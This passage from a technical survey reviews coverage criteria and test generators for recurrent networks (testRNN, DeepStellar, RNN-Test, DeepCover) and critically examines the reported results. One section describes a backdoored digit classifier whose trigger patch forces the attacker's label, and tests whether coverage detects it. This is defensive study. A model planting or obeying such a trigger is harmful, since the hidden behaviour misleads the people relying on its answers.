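where ρ̄ is the average correlation between different steps in the same segment. If every step has the same value, ρ̄ is 1 and averaging loses nothing. With 20 steps and a correlation of 0.5, the averages keep 52.5% of the variance, and the rest was variation inside the segments. Shorter segments usually keep more, partly because nearby steps are more alike. With four steps and a correlation of 0.8, the figure is 85%. In the 12 real series that Butler and Kazakov measured, differences in autocorrelation (how strongly values resemble earlier ones) accounted for about 90% of the differences in how much spread remained with 20 points per segment.

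*Fast and Exact Similarity Search in less than a Blink* (2024) describes averaging as a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and smooths out fast ones. An oscillation that repeats every 20 steps disappears from 20-step averages, because each segment contains one full cycle. A tester who expects a network to fail when its state oscillates quickly needs segments much shorter than the cycle.

### Shortening the window

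A shorter window restores detail without increasing the number of possible symbolic words. In the "horrible" example, suppose the window covers only input words 11 to 20, in five segments of two. The segment averages are 4.6, 6.85, 5.16, 4.74 and 4.63, which give the symbolic word bcbbb. Without the jump, it would have been bbbbb. This calculation keeps σ at 2. testRNN would recompute σ from the shorter segments, but the c would become a b only if σ exceeded 4.3.

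However, the ten-step window leaves out the other 490 steps of the input. A decisive word before the window can affect the result only if its influence on the hidden state lasts until the window, and a word after the window can't affect it at all. This matters less for digits, which usually lie between rows 4 and 24, with blank rows above and below. Huang and colleagues chose the window for digits for that reason. They found no such regularity in reviews, where a sensitive word can appear anywhere, so no single short window is a natural choice.

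Several short windows would be a compromise. At two steps per letter, a single word covering 100 steps has 50 letters, which gives 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible words. Ten separate windows of ten steps each have only 2,430 possible words in total. Each test produces one word in every window, so the same tests count towards covering all ten. If the words were equally likely and the windows independent, covering every word in all ten windows would take about 2,000 tests, compared with 1,480 for one window. This approach would miss relations between windows, such as a peak near the start that matters only if another follows near the end.

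### Choosing the number of symbols and segments

Research on SAX offers several ways to choose these numbers, but most of it is about finding similar series or classifying them. Lin and colleagues considered it infeasible to work out the best balance between alphabet size and word length analytically, because it depends so heavily on the data. They instead tried alphabets of 3 to 11 letters and words of 2 to 9 letters on subsequences from 50 datasets. For each combination, they measured how close MINDIST, the distance between words, came to the true distance between the series. Small alphabets did poorly and large ones brought diminishing returns, so they suggest 5 to 8 symbols where storage is limited. This advice does not apply directly to testRNN, which does not use MINDIST and needs more tests for each extra symbol.

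Settings that work well for classification can be far too large for measuring coverage. *Empirical Studies on Symbolic Aggregation Approximation Under Statistical Perspectives for Knowledge Discovery* (2015) averaged the ten best-classifying settings for each of seven datasets. The averages ranged from 5 to 9 symbols and from 11 to 48 segments. Even 5 symbols and 11 segments give about 49 million possible words, and covering them all would take almost 900 million tests if the words were equally likely. A classifier can work with such a large vocabulary because it uses only the words that appear in the data, whereas a coverage score based on |Γ|^w counts every possible word.

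The same paper proposes a score for judging whether SAX suits a dataset. The score combines the error in reconstructing the series from its symbols with the difference between the distributions of the symbols and the original values. Classification with SAX did better than classification with the raw data on all four datasets that scored below 0.2, and worse on all four that scored above it. However, the threshold comes from these same eight datasets.

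Other methods choose the settings automatically. Castro and Azevedo, in *Automatically Estimating iSAX Parameters*, give a more complex series a longer word. They measure complexity as the square root of the sum of squared differences between neighbouring values, so a jagged curve scores higher than a smooth one. They then give each segment its own alphabet of 2 to 32 symbols, with fewer symbols where the values vary more around the segment's average. This can describe each series well, but if every test has its own word length and alphabets, there is no common list of words to cover. A tester could instead use the complexity of all the training curves to choose one setting for the whole test suite.

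Zan and Yamana (2017), in *Dynamic SAX parameter estimation for time series*, base one of their two methods for choosing segment size on the Shannon sampling theorem, which says that regular samples capture an oscillation only if there are more than two per cycle. They choose the alphabet size from the distribution of the segment averages, and report high classification accuracy. The method based on the sampling theorem is easier to apply to testing, because it starts from the fastest change that the symbols should preserve.

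Alphabet sizes can also differ between segments while staying the same for every test. *SAIL*, a web tool for comparing seven symbolic methods on more than 100 datasets, includes SPARTAN, which varies the sizes this way because information is often concentrated in part of a series. The number of possible words is the product of the alphabet sizes, so alphabets of 2, 4, 5, 3 and 2 symbols give 240 words, almost the same as testRNN's 243, but describe the middle of the window in more detail. On the digit network, this would use fewer symbols for the last rows, where the hidden state changes little.

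### Where to put the breakpoints

The boundaries between symbols must be chosen separately from the number of symbols. *ASTRIDE* (2023) sets them at quantiles. For three symbols, it sorts the values and cuts the list at one third and two thirds, so that each symbol is equally common in the data used to set the boundaries. Unlike Castro and Azevedo's method, *ASTRIDE* builds one dictionary of symbols for all the series in a dataset, which a coverage criterion requires. *Distribution-Wise Symbolic Aggregate ApproXimation (dwSAX)* also adapts the boundaries to data that are not normally distributed, to make fuller use of the alphabet.

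The two data-driven methods of Bountrogiannis and colleagues both begin by estimating the distribution of the segment averages. The first aims to reduce the average squared error. It gives each symbol a representative value, places each breakpoint midway between neighbouring values, then moves each value to the mean of its range. It repeats the last two steps until the values settle. The second method makes each peak in the distribution a symbol, so the data determine the alphabet size.

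Symbols with unequal frequencies are sometimes better for testing. Suppose that 90% of the segment averages lie close to 2 and the other 10% close to 9. With three equally common symbols, both breakpoints fall inside the cluster around 2, where the differences may mean little, and the top symbol combines all the values near 9 with many near 2. The peak-finding method would give the rare high values their own symbol. Words containing that symbol would be harder to reach, but the coverage score would then show whether the tests ever reached the high values.

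Whichever aim a tester prefers, it is easy to check how often each symbol appears. Butler and Kazakov use the chi-squared test, which compares the observed count O of each symbol with the expected count E:

```
X²  =  sum over all symbols of (O − E)² / E
```

For example, suppose 300 inputs give 123 a's, 90 b's and 87 c's in the first position. The expected count is 100 each, so X² is (529 + 100 + 169)/100 = 7.98. If the three symbols were equally likely, X² would exceed 5.99 less than 5% of the time, so they probably are not equally likely. Testing each position separately is best, because the letters within a word depend on each other.

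Butler and Kazakov's one normally distributed series passed this test in seven of eight cases after they normalised the averages. Normalising the exchange-rate series again made the frequencies less equal in four of eight cases, so they advise checking the averages first. Some words can be more common than others even when all letters are equally common, so a tester has to count whole words as well.

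### From a test budget to a setting

The test budget limits the number of words, and the shortest event that matters limits segment length. The following procedure uses both limits. In its example, the tester has a budget of 10,000 tests for a film-review network and wants to detect any hidden-state change that lasts at least six steps.

1. **Choose the segment length.** An event of L steps always fills at least one whole segment if the segments are no longer than (L + 1)/2 steps. For six steps, the longest whole-number choice is three. The full height of the event then appears in at least one average.
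2. **Choose the alphabet size and word length.** The expected number of tests must fit the budget. Three symbols and six segments give 729 words and about 5,200 expected tests. A seventh segment would raise this to about 18,000, which is too many.
3. **Set the window.** Six segments of three steps make a window of 18 steps. If important events can happen anywhere in the last 100 steps or so, six such windows cover steps 393 to 500. Covering all of them would take about 6,500 tests if the words were equally likely and the windows independent.
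4. **Set the breakpoints from training data, then fix them.** Insert events of the relevant height into some recorded curves and check that the words change. A rise that starts in the top range cannot change the letter, so the top breakpoint may have to be higher or the alphabet larger.
5. **Run a pilot.** If the words were equally likely, 1,000 independent inputs would produce about 540 of the 729 words in each window. If far fewer appear, random testing will probably not cover the rest within the budget. The tester can then use fewer symbols, accept lower coverage or search for the missing words directly. Shortening the word is also possible, but it shortens the window too.
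6. **Recalculate coverage with nearby settings.** Try one symbol more and one fewer, and shift the windows by a step or two. The tester can do this from the saved curves without running the network again. If a small shift changes which of two test suites scores higher, the difference between their scores is not a good reason to prefer one.

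## How testRNN searches for missing words, and what it found

When random testing leaves words uncovered, testRNN can search for them directly. It takes an existing test whose curve comes close to a missing word and keeps altering it until the word appears. Huang and colleagues found that this search raised temporal coverage on all four LSTM networks they tried. The largest increase was on a video network, from 31% to 66%. The number of failures rose much less than coverage did.

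### The main loop

testRNN keeps a pool of tests, which at first holds only the seeds, and records which seed each later test comes from. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a test from the pool. Tests that nearly meet an uncovered condition, or that have already caused an error, go to the front of the queue.
2. Mutate it.
3. Add the mutant to the pool, and record its word and any other coverage conditions it meets.
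4. Apply the oracle. The mutant fails if it lies within a fixed distance of its original seed and the network gives it a different answer.
5. Stop when coverage reaches a target or the tool has made a set number of tests.

Unlike DeepStellar, testRNN adds every mutant to the pool, including those that fail or add no coverage.

Step 4 measures distance from the original seed rather than from the previous mutant, so many small changes can add up to more than the limit. If each mutation moves an input by 0.3 in the same direction and the limit is 1, the third mutant is 0.9 from the seed and can count as a failure, but the fourth is 1.2 away and cannot. The fourth still joins the pool, and its word still counts as covered. Part of a coverage score can therefore come from inputs too far from their seeds for the oracle to apply.

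The paper also gives two versions of the oracle. In the text, the tool compares the mutant's label with the label of a known sample, but in the pseudocode it compares it with the label of the test it has just mutated. They disagree when the network already misclassifies that test. A mutant that restores the correct label would then count as a failure under the pseudocode but not under the text.

### Changing an input without changing the right answer

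For images, testRNN adds Gaussian noise, a small random amount drawn from a bell curve, to every pixel. It clips the results to keep pixel values valid in digit images. For video, it adds the noise to the frames, which pass through an image-recognition network before reaching the LSTM.

Adding noise would turn text into nonsense, so for film reviews Huang and colleagues use four operations from EDA, a toolkit for enlarging sets of training text: replacing words with synonyms, inserting words, swapping words and deleting words. The distance between the original review and the altered one is roughly the share of words changed, and the limit is 5%, or ten words in a 200-word review. Huang and colleagues say that all four operations preserve the meaning, but deleting "not" from "not worth watching" turns criticism into praise. A network that changed its answer in response would be right, but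 testRNN would still record a failure.

The mutation for molecules avoids this problem. The network reads each molecule as a SMILES string, a standard way to write chemical structures in letters and symbols, and most molecules have several valid strings. For example, CCO and OCC both stand for ethanol. testRNN shuffles the order of the atoms and writes a new string for the same molecule, so the correct answer cannot change and no distance limit is needed. But this network predicts a number instead of a class, and Huang and colleagues do not say how much the prediction must change to count as a failure.

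### Steering a test towards a missing word

When random mutation no longer raises coverage much, testRNN switches to a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with the existing test closest to the missing word and makes several random mutants of it. It ranks them all by closeness to the word, keeps the best few, mutates those, and repeats until the word appears or it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

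Genetic algorithms usually also combine two parents, a step called crossover. Huang and colleagues leave it out because joining part of one review to part of another may not make a valid review. The remaining search is greedy, meaning it always works from the best tests found so far. It selects these from both the parents and their mutants, so the best distance never gets worse. However, the search can get stuck if every route to the target first leads away from it.

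The distance to a word is the sum of the distances from each segment average to the range of the target letter. An average already inside the range adds nothing. Take the curve from the earlier worked example, whose word was acbab, and suppose that the missing word is bbcca:

| Segment | Normalised average | Target letter | Target range | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | b | −0.43 to 0.43 | 0.57 |
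| 2 | 0.9 | b | −0.43 to 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.1 | c | above 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −0.8 | c | above 0.43 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 0.2 | a | below −0.43 | 0.63 |

The total is 3.23. Suppose a mutant has the averages −0.7, 0.7, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. Its total is lower, at 0.27 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.63 + 0.53 = 1.83, so the search keeps it. Its word, acbbb, still has no letter in the right place, so counting only matching letters would have shown no progress.

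The other two criteria are easier to target because each condition needs only one value to cross one threshold. For example, if the rescaled forget-gate average at some step is 0.65 and the threshold is 0.8, the distance to the threshold is 0.15.

Huang and colleagues deliberately did not target coverage conditions in the first version of the tool, to prevent "gaming against criteria". A generator that targets a criterion can raise its coverage score with tests that are otherwise useless. Because the later version does target these conditions, its results need a measure of success other than coverage.

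### Four networks

| Network | Task | Structure | Performance on test data | Oracle's distance limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognise handwritten digits | Two LSTM layers, then two ordinary layers | 98.7% correct | 0.01 |
| IMDB | Tell favourable film reviews from hostile ones | Word-embedding layer, LSTM, ordinary layer | 86.2% correct | 5% of words |
| Lipophilicity | Predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat | Character-embedding layer, LSTM, ordinary layer | Root-mean-square error of 0.63 | None |
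| UCF101 | Recognise 101 human actions in videos | VGG16 image network, then LSTM | 88.6% correct | 0.1 |

For each network, Huang and colleagues drew 200 seeds from the training data, then generated 10,000 tests by random mutation and 10,000 with the targeted search (2,000 of each for molecules). The results are averages over five runs.

| Network | Temporal coverage: seeds | Random | Targeted | Adversarial samples: random | Targeted | Seeds with a failure: random | Targeted |
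|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34% | 66% | 79% | 226 | 244 | 18 | 32 |
| IMDB | 24% | 77% | 82% | 308 | 367 | 88 | 97 |
| Lipophilicity | 48% | 91% | 95% | 812 | 834 | 190 | 194 |
| UCF101 | 11% | 31% | 66% | 3,613 | 4,201 | 112 | 156 |

On the digit network, targeted mutation found about 32 more words than random mutation but only 18 more failures, an increase of 8%. On the video network it found about 85 more words and 588 more failures, an increase of 16%. The film reviews had the largest proportional rise in failures, 19%, although coverage rose by only about 12 words. The gain in coverage therefore did not reliably predict the gain in failures.

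The number of seeds with at least one failure is better evidence for the targeted search than the total number of failures, because one fragile seed can produce dozens. It rose from 18 to 32 on digits and from 112 to 156 on videos. Larger changes may explain part of the rise. The average adversarial digit from the targeted search differed from its seed by 1.50, compared with 1.18 for random mutation, and the videos showed a similar gap. On reviews, however, the targeted search found more failures with smaller changes.

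These averages are also far above the oracle's limits. By definition, an adversarial digit should lie within 0.01 of its seed, but the digit averages exceed 1. The review and video averages are above their limits too. The averages and limits may use different units, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

The targeted search may also have used more computation than random testing. As Huang and colleagues describe the algorithm, each search adds only its final result to the test suite and discards the other mutants it tried. Ten thousand targeted tests could therefore require many times more runs of the network than ten thousand random ones. A comparison with equal numbers of runs would show whether targeting words finds fragile seeds faster than trying more random mutants.

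Random mutation sometimes keeps raising coverage as more tests are run. When Berthier and colleagues used it on an LSTM that classifies images of clothing, temporal coverage was 79% after 1,000 tests, 89% after 2,000 and 98% after 10,000. The share of tests that failed hardly changed, at 15%, 18% and 16%. The 1,606 failures in the 10,000 tests came from only 51 seeds.

### Do failures produce new words?

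If adversarial samples put the network into unusual states, they should produce words that harmless mutants rarely do. Huang and colleagues checked this by adding harmless mutants until coverage levelled off and then adding adversarial samples. Coverage rose again, and temporal coverage on film reviews rose steeply. This is some evidence that words and failures are related, since further harmless mutants would probably have added little. It does not mean that most new words come with failures, as the digit network reached 32 more words with only 18 more failures.

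Huang and colleagues also suggest using coverage as a stopping rule when comparing the robustness of two networks. The tester generates tests for each network until both reach the same temporal coverage, then compares the share of tests that fail and the number of fragile seeds, meaning seeds with at least one failure. In one pair of molecule networks, the first did worse on both measures, with 37% of tests failing and 191 fragile seeds, against 1% and 44 for the second. In a pair of review networks, the first had a lower failure rate, 3.9% against 4.7%, but more fragile seeds, 138 against 68. It took 5,841 tests to reach the target coverage, while the second took 1,575. Under this rule, a network that reaches new words slowly undergoes more tests and so has more chances to fail.

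### Seeds from more classes

Temporal coverage also depends on how varied the seeds are. Huang and colleagues compared seeds from a single class, such as one digit, with the same number of seeds from several classes. They used 100 seeds and 5,000 tests, except for molecules, where they used 10 seeds and 2,000 tests.

| Network | Classes among the seeds | Neuron coverage | Temporal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
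| MNIST | 1 | 93% | 38% |
| MNIST | 10 | 100% | 79% |
| IMDB | 1 | 100% | 24% |
| IMDB | 2 | 100% | 64% |
| Lipophilicity | 1 | 81% | 4% |
| Lipophilicity | 10 | 100% | 90% |
| UCF101 | 1 | 100% | 16% |
| UCF101 | 10 | 100% | 67% |

Huang and colleagues treat each class as a separate function of the network and conclude that their criteria approximate how many functions the tests have exercised. The effect has the same direction on all four networks, but its size partly depends on which class they chose. In the molecule experiment, the single class produced only 4% of the words, which must be unusually low, because ten classes together produced 90% and so averaged at least 9% each.

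A tester with labelled seeds can also count the classes directly. Temporal coverage would be more useful if it revealed a lack of variety within a class, for example if all the sevens in a test suite had the same style, but the experiment does not test this.

### Neuron coverage on an LSTM

The neuron coverage column shows why ordinary neuron coverage is a weak criterion for these networks. Huang and colleagues treat each entry of the hidden state as a neuron and count it as covered if it rises above zero in any test. An entry has many chances to do that in a sequence of 28 or 500 steps, so even seeds from a single class are nearly always enough to cover it.

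Huang and colleagues tested whether neuron coverage could replace their own criteria by building minimal test suites, in which removing any test lowers the coverage of a chosen criterion. Suites with full neuron coverage had temporal coverage of 10% on digits, 2% on reviews, 3% on molecules and 15% on videos. A stricter criterion, k-multisection coverage, divides each neuron's range into ten parts and counts the parts that the tests reach. Minimal suites for this criterion also had full neuron coverage and had higher temporal coverage, up to 44% on digits.

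These results confirm that a suite can have full neuron coverage and still miss most words. They do not measure how poor neuron coverage is as a way to choose tests, because each test produces only one word and Huang and colleagues do not report how many tests the suites contained. The 2% on reviews is about five words, and if that suite had five tests, no other five could have produced more. A random suite of the same size would have been a useful baseline.

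### The backdoor test

Huang and colleagues also tried their criteria on backdoors, which an attacker plants during training. They trained one normal digit classifier and one with a backdoor. The second still classified 98.7% of ordinary test images correctly, but it gave the attacker's answer for every image that contained the trigger, a small patch of altered pixels.

They measured coverage for the training images of one digit, then added either clean test images or images with the trigger. The table gives temporal coverage for the network with the backdoor.

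| Digit | Training images | With clean images added | With trigger images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| 6 | 60% | 60% | 63% |
| 9 | 27% | 27% | 29% |

The increases of two or three percentage points correspond to about five to seven new words. Step-wise coverage also rose slightly, but boundary coverage did not change. In the normal network, the trigger images added no more coverage than clean images did, so the new words came from the backdoor and not just from the altered pixels.

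The effect is small but consistent across the three digits. Its use for detection is limited because the tester needs images that already contain the trigger. Huang and colleagues claim only that the criteria are sensitive to backdoors and say that accurate detection would need more refined criteria. They did not test whether searching for missing words would lead a tester to an unknown trigger.

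### The comparison with DeepStellar

Huang and colleagues also compared testRNN with DeepStellar on a digit network. Both tools started from the same 100 seeds and generated 100,000 tests. Huang and colleagues then extracted minimal suites from those tests. The table gives the number of adversarial samples among the tests and the coverage of the minimal suites. The first row gives the coverage of the seeds alone.

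| Tests | Adversarial samples | Basic state | Basic transition | Boundary | Step-wise | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seeds | – | 45% | 11% | 14% | 38% | 24% |
| DeepStellar, state guidance | 1,588 | 80% | 32% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| DeepStellar, transition guidance | 1,661 | 82% | 63% | 10% | 24% | 20% |
| testRNN, random | 1,778 | 78% | 63% | 57% | 67% | 70% |
| testRNN, targeted | 1,830 | 78% | 64% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

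Huang and colleagues conclude that testRNN is better at finding bugs, but the differences in the number of failures found are small, and testRNN's criteria can explain little of them. Random mutation already found more failures than either DeepStellar strategy. Targeting the missing words then raised temporal coverage from 70% to 100% but added only 52 failures, about 3%.

The oracle's distance limit may also have affected the result. Huang and colleagues note that fewer mutants count as failures when the limit is smaller. They also found that DeepStellar's adversarial samples mostly lie further from their seeds than testRNN's, so a tight limit may have excluded more of DeepStellar's mutants.

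Huang and colleagues conclude that testRNN's tests do well on DeepStellar's coverage criteria, but that DeepStellar's tests do not do well on testRNN's. The results support the first claim, since testRNN's suites came within four percentage points of DeepStellar's on state coverage and matched them on transition coverage. The second claim is based on the minimal suites, whose sizes the paper does not report.

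The seeds alone covered 24% of the words. DeepStellar started from the same seeds, but its minimal suites covered only 12% and 20%. Extracting the minimal suites must have removed tests that produced additional words. The same happened with boundary and step-wise coverage.

Minimal suites for DeepStellar can be much smaller than those for testRNN, because one digit image passes through 28 hidden states and can visit up to 28 cells. On the grid that Du and colleagues used most, training images visited 632 cells of a digit LSTM, so as few as 19 images could in principle cover 80% of them. A testRNN suite that covers all 243 words needs at least 243 tests. Comparing the full suites of 100,000 tests, or equal numbers of tests from each, would have been fairer.

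At these settings, the targeted suite scores 78% on basic state coverage and 100% on boundary coverage, which contradicts Huang and colleagues' ranking of basic state coverage as the weaker criterion. They also suspect that some of DeepStellar's conditions are impossible to meet. Every basic condition can be met, since each comes from a training input, but mutants of these 100 seeds may be unable to meet some of them.

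### RNN-Test

A third tool gave the opposite verdict on testRNN's ability to find failures. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *RNN-Test*, proposed two criteria that need no training data:

- **Hidden-state coverage** counts an entry of the hidden state at a given step as covered if it is the largest entry in the vector in some test. Only one entry can be the largest at a time, so a single run of a network with 200 entries covers 0.5% of them.
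- **Cell-state coverage** divides the range of the LSTM's long-term memory into five sections, after squashing it to between −1 and 1. It measures the share of entries that fall in each section.

Like neuron coverage, neither criterion records the order of events.

RNN-Test does not wait for random noise to produce a failure. It uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input most increases a chosen quantity. The quantity has two parts:

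```
Part 1  =  h_(t-1) + c_t − h_t
Part 2  =  the sum of m uncovered values that are closest to their targets
```

In a working LSTM, the output h_t tends to rise with the previous output h_(t-1) and the cell state c_t. The first part of the search pushes them in opposite directions to make the network behave abnormally, and the second part increases coverage. For text, testRNN follows the gradient from one word until it reaches the representation of another, then substitutes the second word for the first.

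Guo and colleagues mainly wanted to test networks that output sequences, such as speech recognisers, for which "a different class" has no meaning. Their oracle therefore checks whether performance gets worse, for example whether a transcript contains more wrong words. To compare their tool with testRNN, they also applied it to an LSTM that classifies MNIST digits:

| Tool | Tests | Adversarial samples | Adversary rate | Average change |
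|---|---|---|---|---|
| testRNN, random | 2,000 | 26 | 1.3% | 1.05 |
| testRNN, targeted | 2,000 | 63 | 3.15% | 4.03 |
| RNN-Test, hidden-state coverage | 500 | 348 | 69.6% | 1.74 |
| RNN-Test, cell-state coverage | 500 | 279 | 55.8% | 1.69 |

Guo and colleagues report that RNN-Test's adversary rate is "52.65% to 66.45% higher" than testRNN's. These figures are percentage-point differences from testRNN's targeted rate of 3.15%, so RNN-Test's rates are about 18 and 22 times as high.

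The comparison has several weaknesses. Guo and colleagues copied testRNN's figures from an earlier report instead of running the tool, and their own network had one LSTM layer instead of two and was less accurate, at 96.9%. The two tools also count tests differently. RNN-Test works on one original image until it finds an adversarial sample, then moves to the next, so its 500 tests are one result per image. testRNN's 2,000 tests also came from 500 images, but each mutant counted as a test.

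Counting images instead of tests removes that last difference. testRNN's 63 failures came from at most 63 of the 500 images, or 12.6%, while RNN-Test succeeded on 69.6%. RNN-Test is still at least five times as successful by this measure, as one would expect of a search that follows the gradient.

Coverage contributes less to this success than the search for abnormal behaviour. On a speech recogniser, the full method worsened the transcripts of all the recordings. Searches guided by coverage alone worsened 55% with cell-state coverage, 40% with hidden-state coverage and 10% with neuron coverage, compared with 41% for random noise. Neuron coverage did worst on a language model that had only 20 neurons by Guo and colleagues' count. Four inputs at most were enough for full coverage of that model, and a search guided by neuron coverage found no adversarial inputs. Guo and colleagues also found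 weak or even negative correlations between coverage scores and the damage that tests did.

### Many failures or varied ones

Huang and colleagues argue that a tester with a limited budget should look for defects that are both diverse and natural, because repairing those most improves reliability in use. They would therefore not accept the number of failures as the main measure. One repair may remove thousands of failures around a single weak point, and it does little for reliability if users never supply such inputs. Gradient-based attacks are especially likely to produce such a cluster.

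The diversity comparison used two digit images and equal numbers of adversarial samples from testRNN and a gradient attack. It also included samples from DeepStellar. The diversity score is the negative of the average cosine similarity between the changes that different tests make to a seed. It is −1 if all the changes point the same way and approaches 0 if they point in many different directions.

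| Seed | Measure | testRNN | DeepStellar | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diversity | −0.277 | −0.468 | −0.598 |
| 2 | Diversity | −0.289 | −0.438 | −0.556 |
| 1 | Average change | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| 2 | Average change | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.013 |

testRNN's samples were the most varied and the closest to their seeds, but the coverage criteria may not be the reason. Independent noise on the 784 pixels of a digit image gives changes that are almost at right angles to one another. A hundred such changes would score about −0.01 without any guidance. Huang and colleagues did not include noise without coverage guidance in this comparison, so it does not separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of the mutation.

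Distance from the seed is also a doubtful measure of how natural an image is. Rotating a handwritten 7 by a few degrees changes many pixels, which puts it far from its seed, but people often write tilted sevens. Adding faint noise to every pixel is a much smaller change, but handwriting is less likely to produce it. The argument for testRNN is stronger for text. In one pair of altered reviews that Huang and colleagues show, the gradient attack made the text hard to understand, while testRNN's version remained readable.

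## DeepCover and the link between coverage and failures

A test suite can visit more abstract states without finding more faults. When testRNN's targeted search raised temporal coverage on a digit network from 70% to 100%, the number of failures rose by only 3%. A coverage criterion requires just one visit to each abstract state, which makes sense if all the inputs that reach a state behave alike. Software testers make a similar assumption about inputs that run the same code, but it is much less safe for abstract states. If 1,000 inputs reach a state and the network misclassifies 20 of them, a single test chosen at random from those inputs covers the state but has only a 2% chance of revealing a problem.

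Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) raised a related objection in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. In their preliminary experiments, adversarial samples appeared throughout the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, while natural inputs were very sparse there. They concluded that earlier tools had probably found faults because they searched for adversarial samples, not because they reached high coverage.

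### Evidence from image classifiers

Most of the evidence comes from feed-forward networks, which process each input in one pass and carry no hidden state between steps. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each with three methods and retrained it on each set of adversarial samples, which gave 100 networks. They measured the coverage of the standard test images on each network under eight criteria and compared it with robustness measures such as the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an image must change before the network's answer can change.

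They measured correlation with Kendall's tau, which is the share of network pairs in which the network with higher coverage is also more robust, minus the share in which it is less robust. For neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, tau was between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, ignoring ties, the network with higher coverage was less robust in about 65% of pairs. The other criteria mostly showed no significant correlation or a weak negative one.

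This comparison keeps the tests fixed and varies the network, whereas a tester usually has one network and wants to compare test suites. The retraining results are closer to that situation, and they show that adding adversarial samples that increased coverage more did not lead to larger gains in robustness.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, compared test suites on the same network, using natural images. To avoid counting one weakness many times, they grouped misclassified images by visual features and by true and predicted classes, and counted each cluster as one fault. To check this, they retrained two networks with 85% of the images from one cluster added to the training data, and repeated this for the ten largest clusters. On average, the retrained networks correctly classified 67% and 69% of the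 held-out images from the same cluster, but only 28% and 30% of those in other clusters. This suggests that the clusters approximate separate faults reasonably well, though imperfectly.

They then drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and correlated coverage with the number of faults exposed. They analyzed each size separately because larger suites tend to have higher coverage and expose more faults. They tested four networks, three small ones for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a 12-layer one for CIFAR-10, which gave 20 correlations per criterion. For neuron coverage, 2 of the 20 were statistically significant, and chance would produce about one. On one MNIST network, boundary coverage correlated with faults at −0.30 for suites of 100 images and +0.32 for suites of 200. Both correlations were significant, but the reversal looks more like noise than a real relationship.

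A measure called geometric diversity did better, and it does not require running the network under test. It describes each image by a row of numbers from a separate image network and calculates

```
G(S) = det(V · Vᵀ)
```

where V contains the rows for all the images in suite S. For two images whose rows have length 1, this equals 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the rows. Identical images score 0, and images whose rows are at right angles score 1. In the same 20 settings, the correlation with faults was between 0.25 and 0.39. Even a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in rank, so diversity is also a weak guide.

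Other work on neuron coverage and related criteria also reports negative results. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks* reports that test suites built to increase neuron coverage detected fewer defects and contained inputs that were less natural. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) found that many existing criteria are insensitive to a suite's ability to detect defects.

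The numbers do not transfer directly to recurrent networks, because these criteria ignore the order of events that testRNN's words are meant to capture. Coverage criteria for recurrent networks have the same underlying problem, though, since many different inputs share a grid cell or a word. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) adds that a test set with high coverage may share the training set's biases. This concern applies especially to DeepStellar's basic criteria, on which the training set itself scores 100%.

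### DeepCover's clusters

Golshanrad and Faghih tried to establish the missing link between coverage and errors for recurrent networks. They trained a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a GRU on MNIST digits and on Mini Speech Commands, which contains recordings of eight words such as "stop" and "left". Each network had 64 hidden units. They dropped the simple network from the speech experiments because its accuracy was poor, which left five networks.

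DeepCover records the hidden states for all the training inputs and groups them with k-means. If a test later produces a hidden state too far from the existing clusters, it adds a new one. To choose the number of clusters, Golshanrad and Faghih look at the last hidden state of each training run, from which the network computes its answer:

```
Purity    =  share of runs whose predicted label is the most common one in their final cluster
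Richness  =  number of runs / number of clusters in which runs end
Goodness  =  Purity¹⁰ × Richness
Scale     =  number of clusters in which runs end / number of labels
```

Purity measures fidelity. If each cluster predicts its most common label, purity is the share of training inputs for which that prediction matches the network's.

Suppose 30 runs end in three clusters of ten. The first has eight 3s and two 5s, the second has only 5s, and the third only 7s. Purity is 28/30, or 93%, richness is 10, and goodness is about 5. Giving every run its own cluster would raise purity to 100% but reduce richness, and therefore goodness, to 1.

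The exponent of 10 determines how much fidelity the method trades for a smaller machine. Halving the number of final clusters doubles richness, so goodness rises unless purity falls by more than about 7%. Goodness would therefore still rise if purity dropped from 98% to 92%, although the machine would then disagree with the network four times as often.

| Network | DeepStellar cells | Purity | DeepCover clusters | Purity |
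|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple | 21 | 49% | 100 | 94% |
| MNIST, LSTM | 655 | 76% | 25 | 93% |
| MNIST, GRU | 7 | 19% | 25 | 97% |
| Speech, LSTM | 187,660 | 99% | 25 | 93% |
| Speech, GRU | 14 | 36% | 15 | 98% |

The clusters preserve the network's answers with few abstract states, but the comparison probably understates how well a grid can perform. Golshanrad and Faghih say they used the best settings for each method, yet a grid with seven occupied cells cannot separate ten digits, and a finer grid would almost certainly have scored higher.

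### Which criteria separated the inputs

DeepCover's six criteria depend only on where a run ends and, in some cases, on which label the network gives it. Golshanrad and Faghih tested them alongside DeepStellar's five, using both DeepStellar's cells and DeepCover's clusters as abstract states. Using both kinds of state on five networks gave ten tests per criterion. The table shows how many were statistically significant.

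| Criterion | What a test must do | MNIST (of 6) | Speech (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New final state | End in an abstract state where no training run ended | 6 | 4 |
| Out-of-boundary final state | End outside the abstract states found in training | 6 | 3 |
| Basic final state | End where some training run ended | 3 | 3 |
| Basic label and final state | End there with a label that a training run also received there | 6 | 4 |
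| The same, weighted | As above, but common pairs count more | 6 | 4 |
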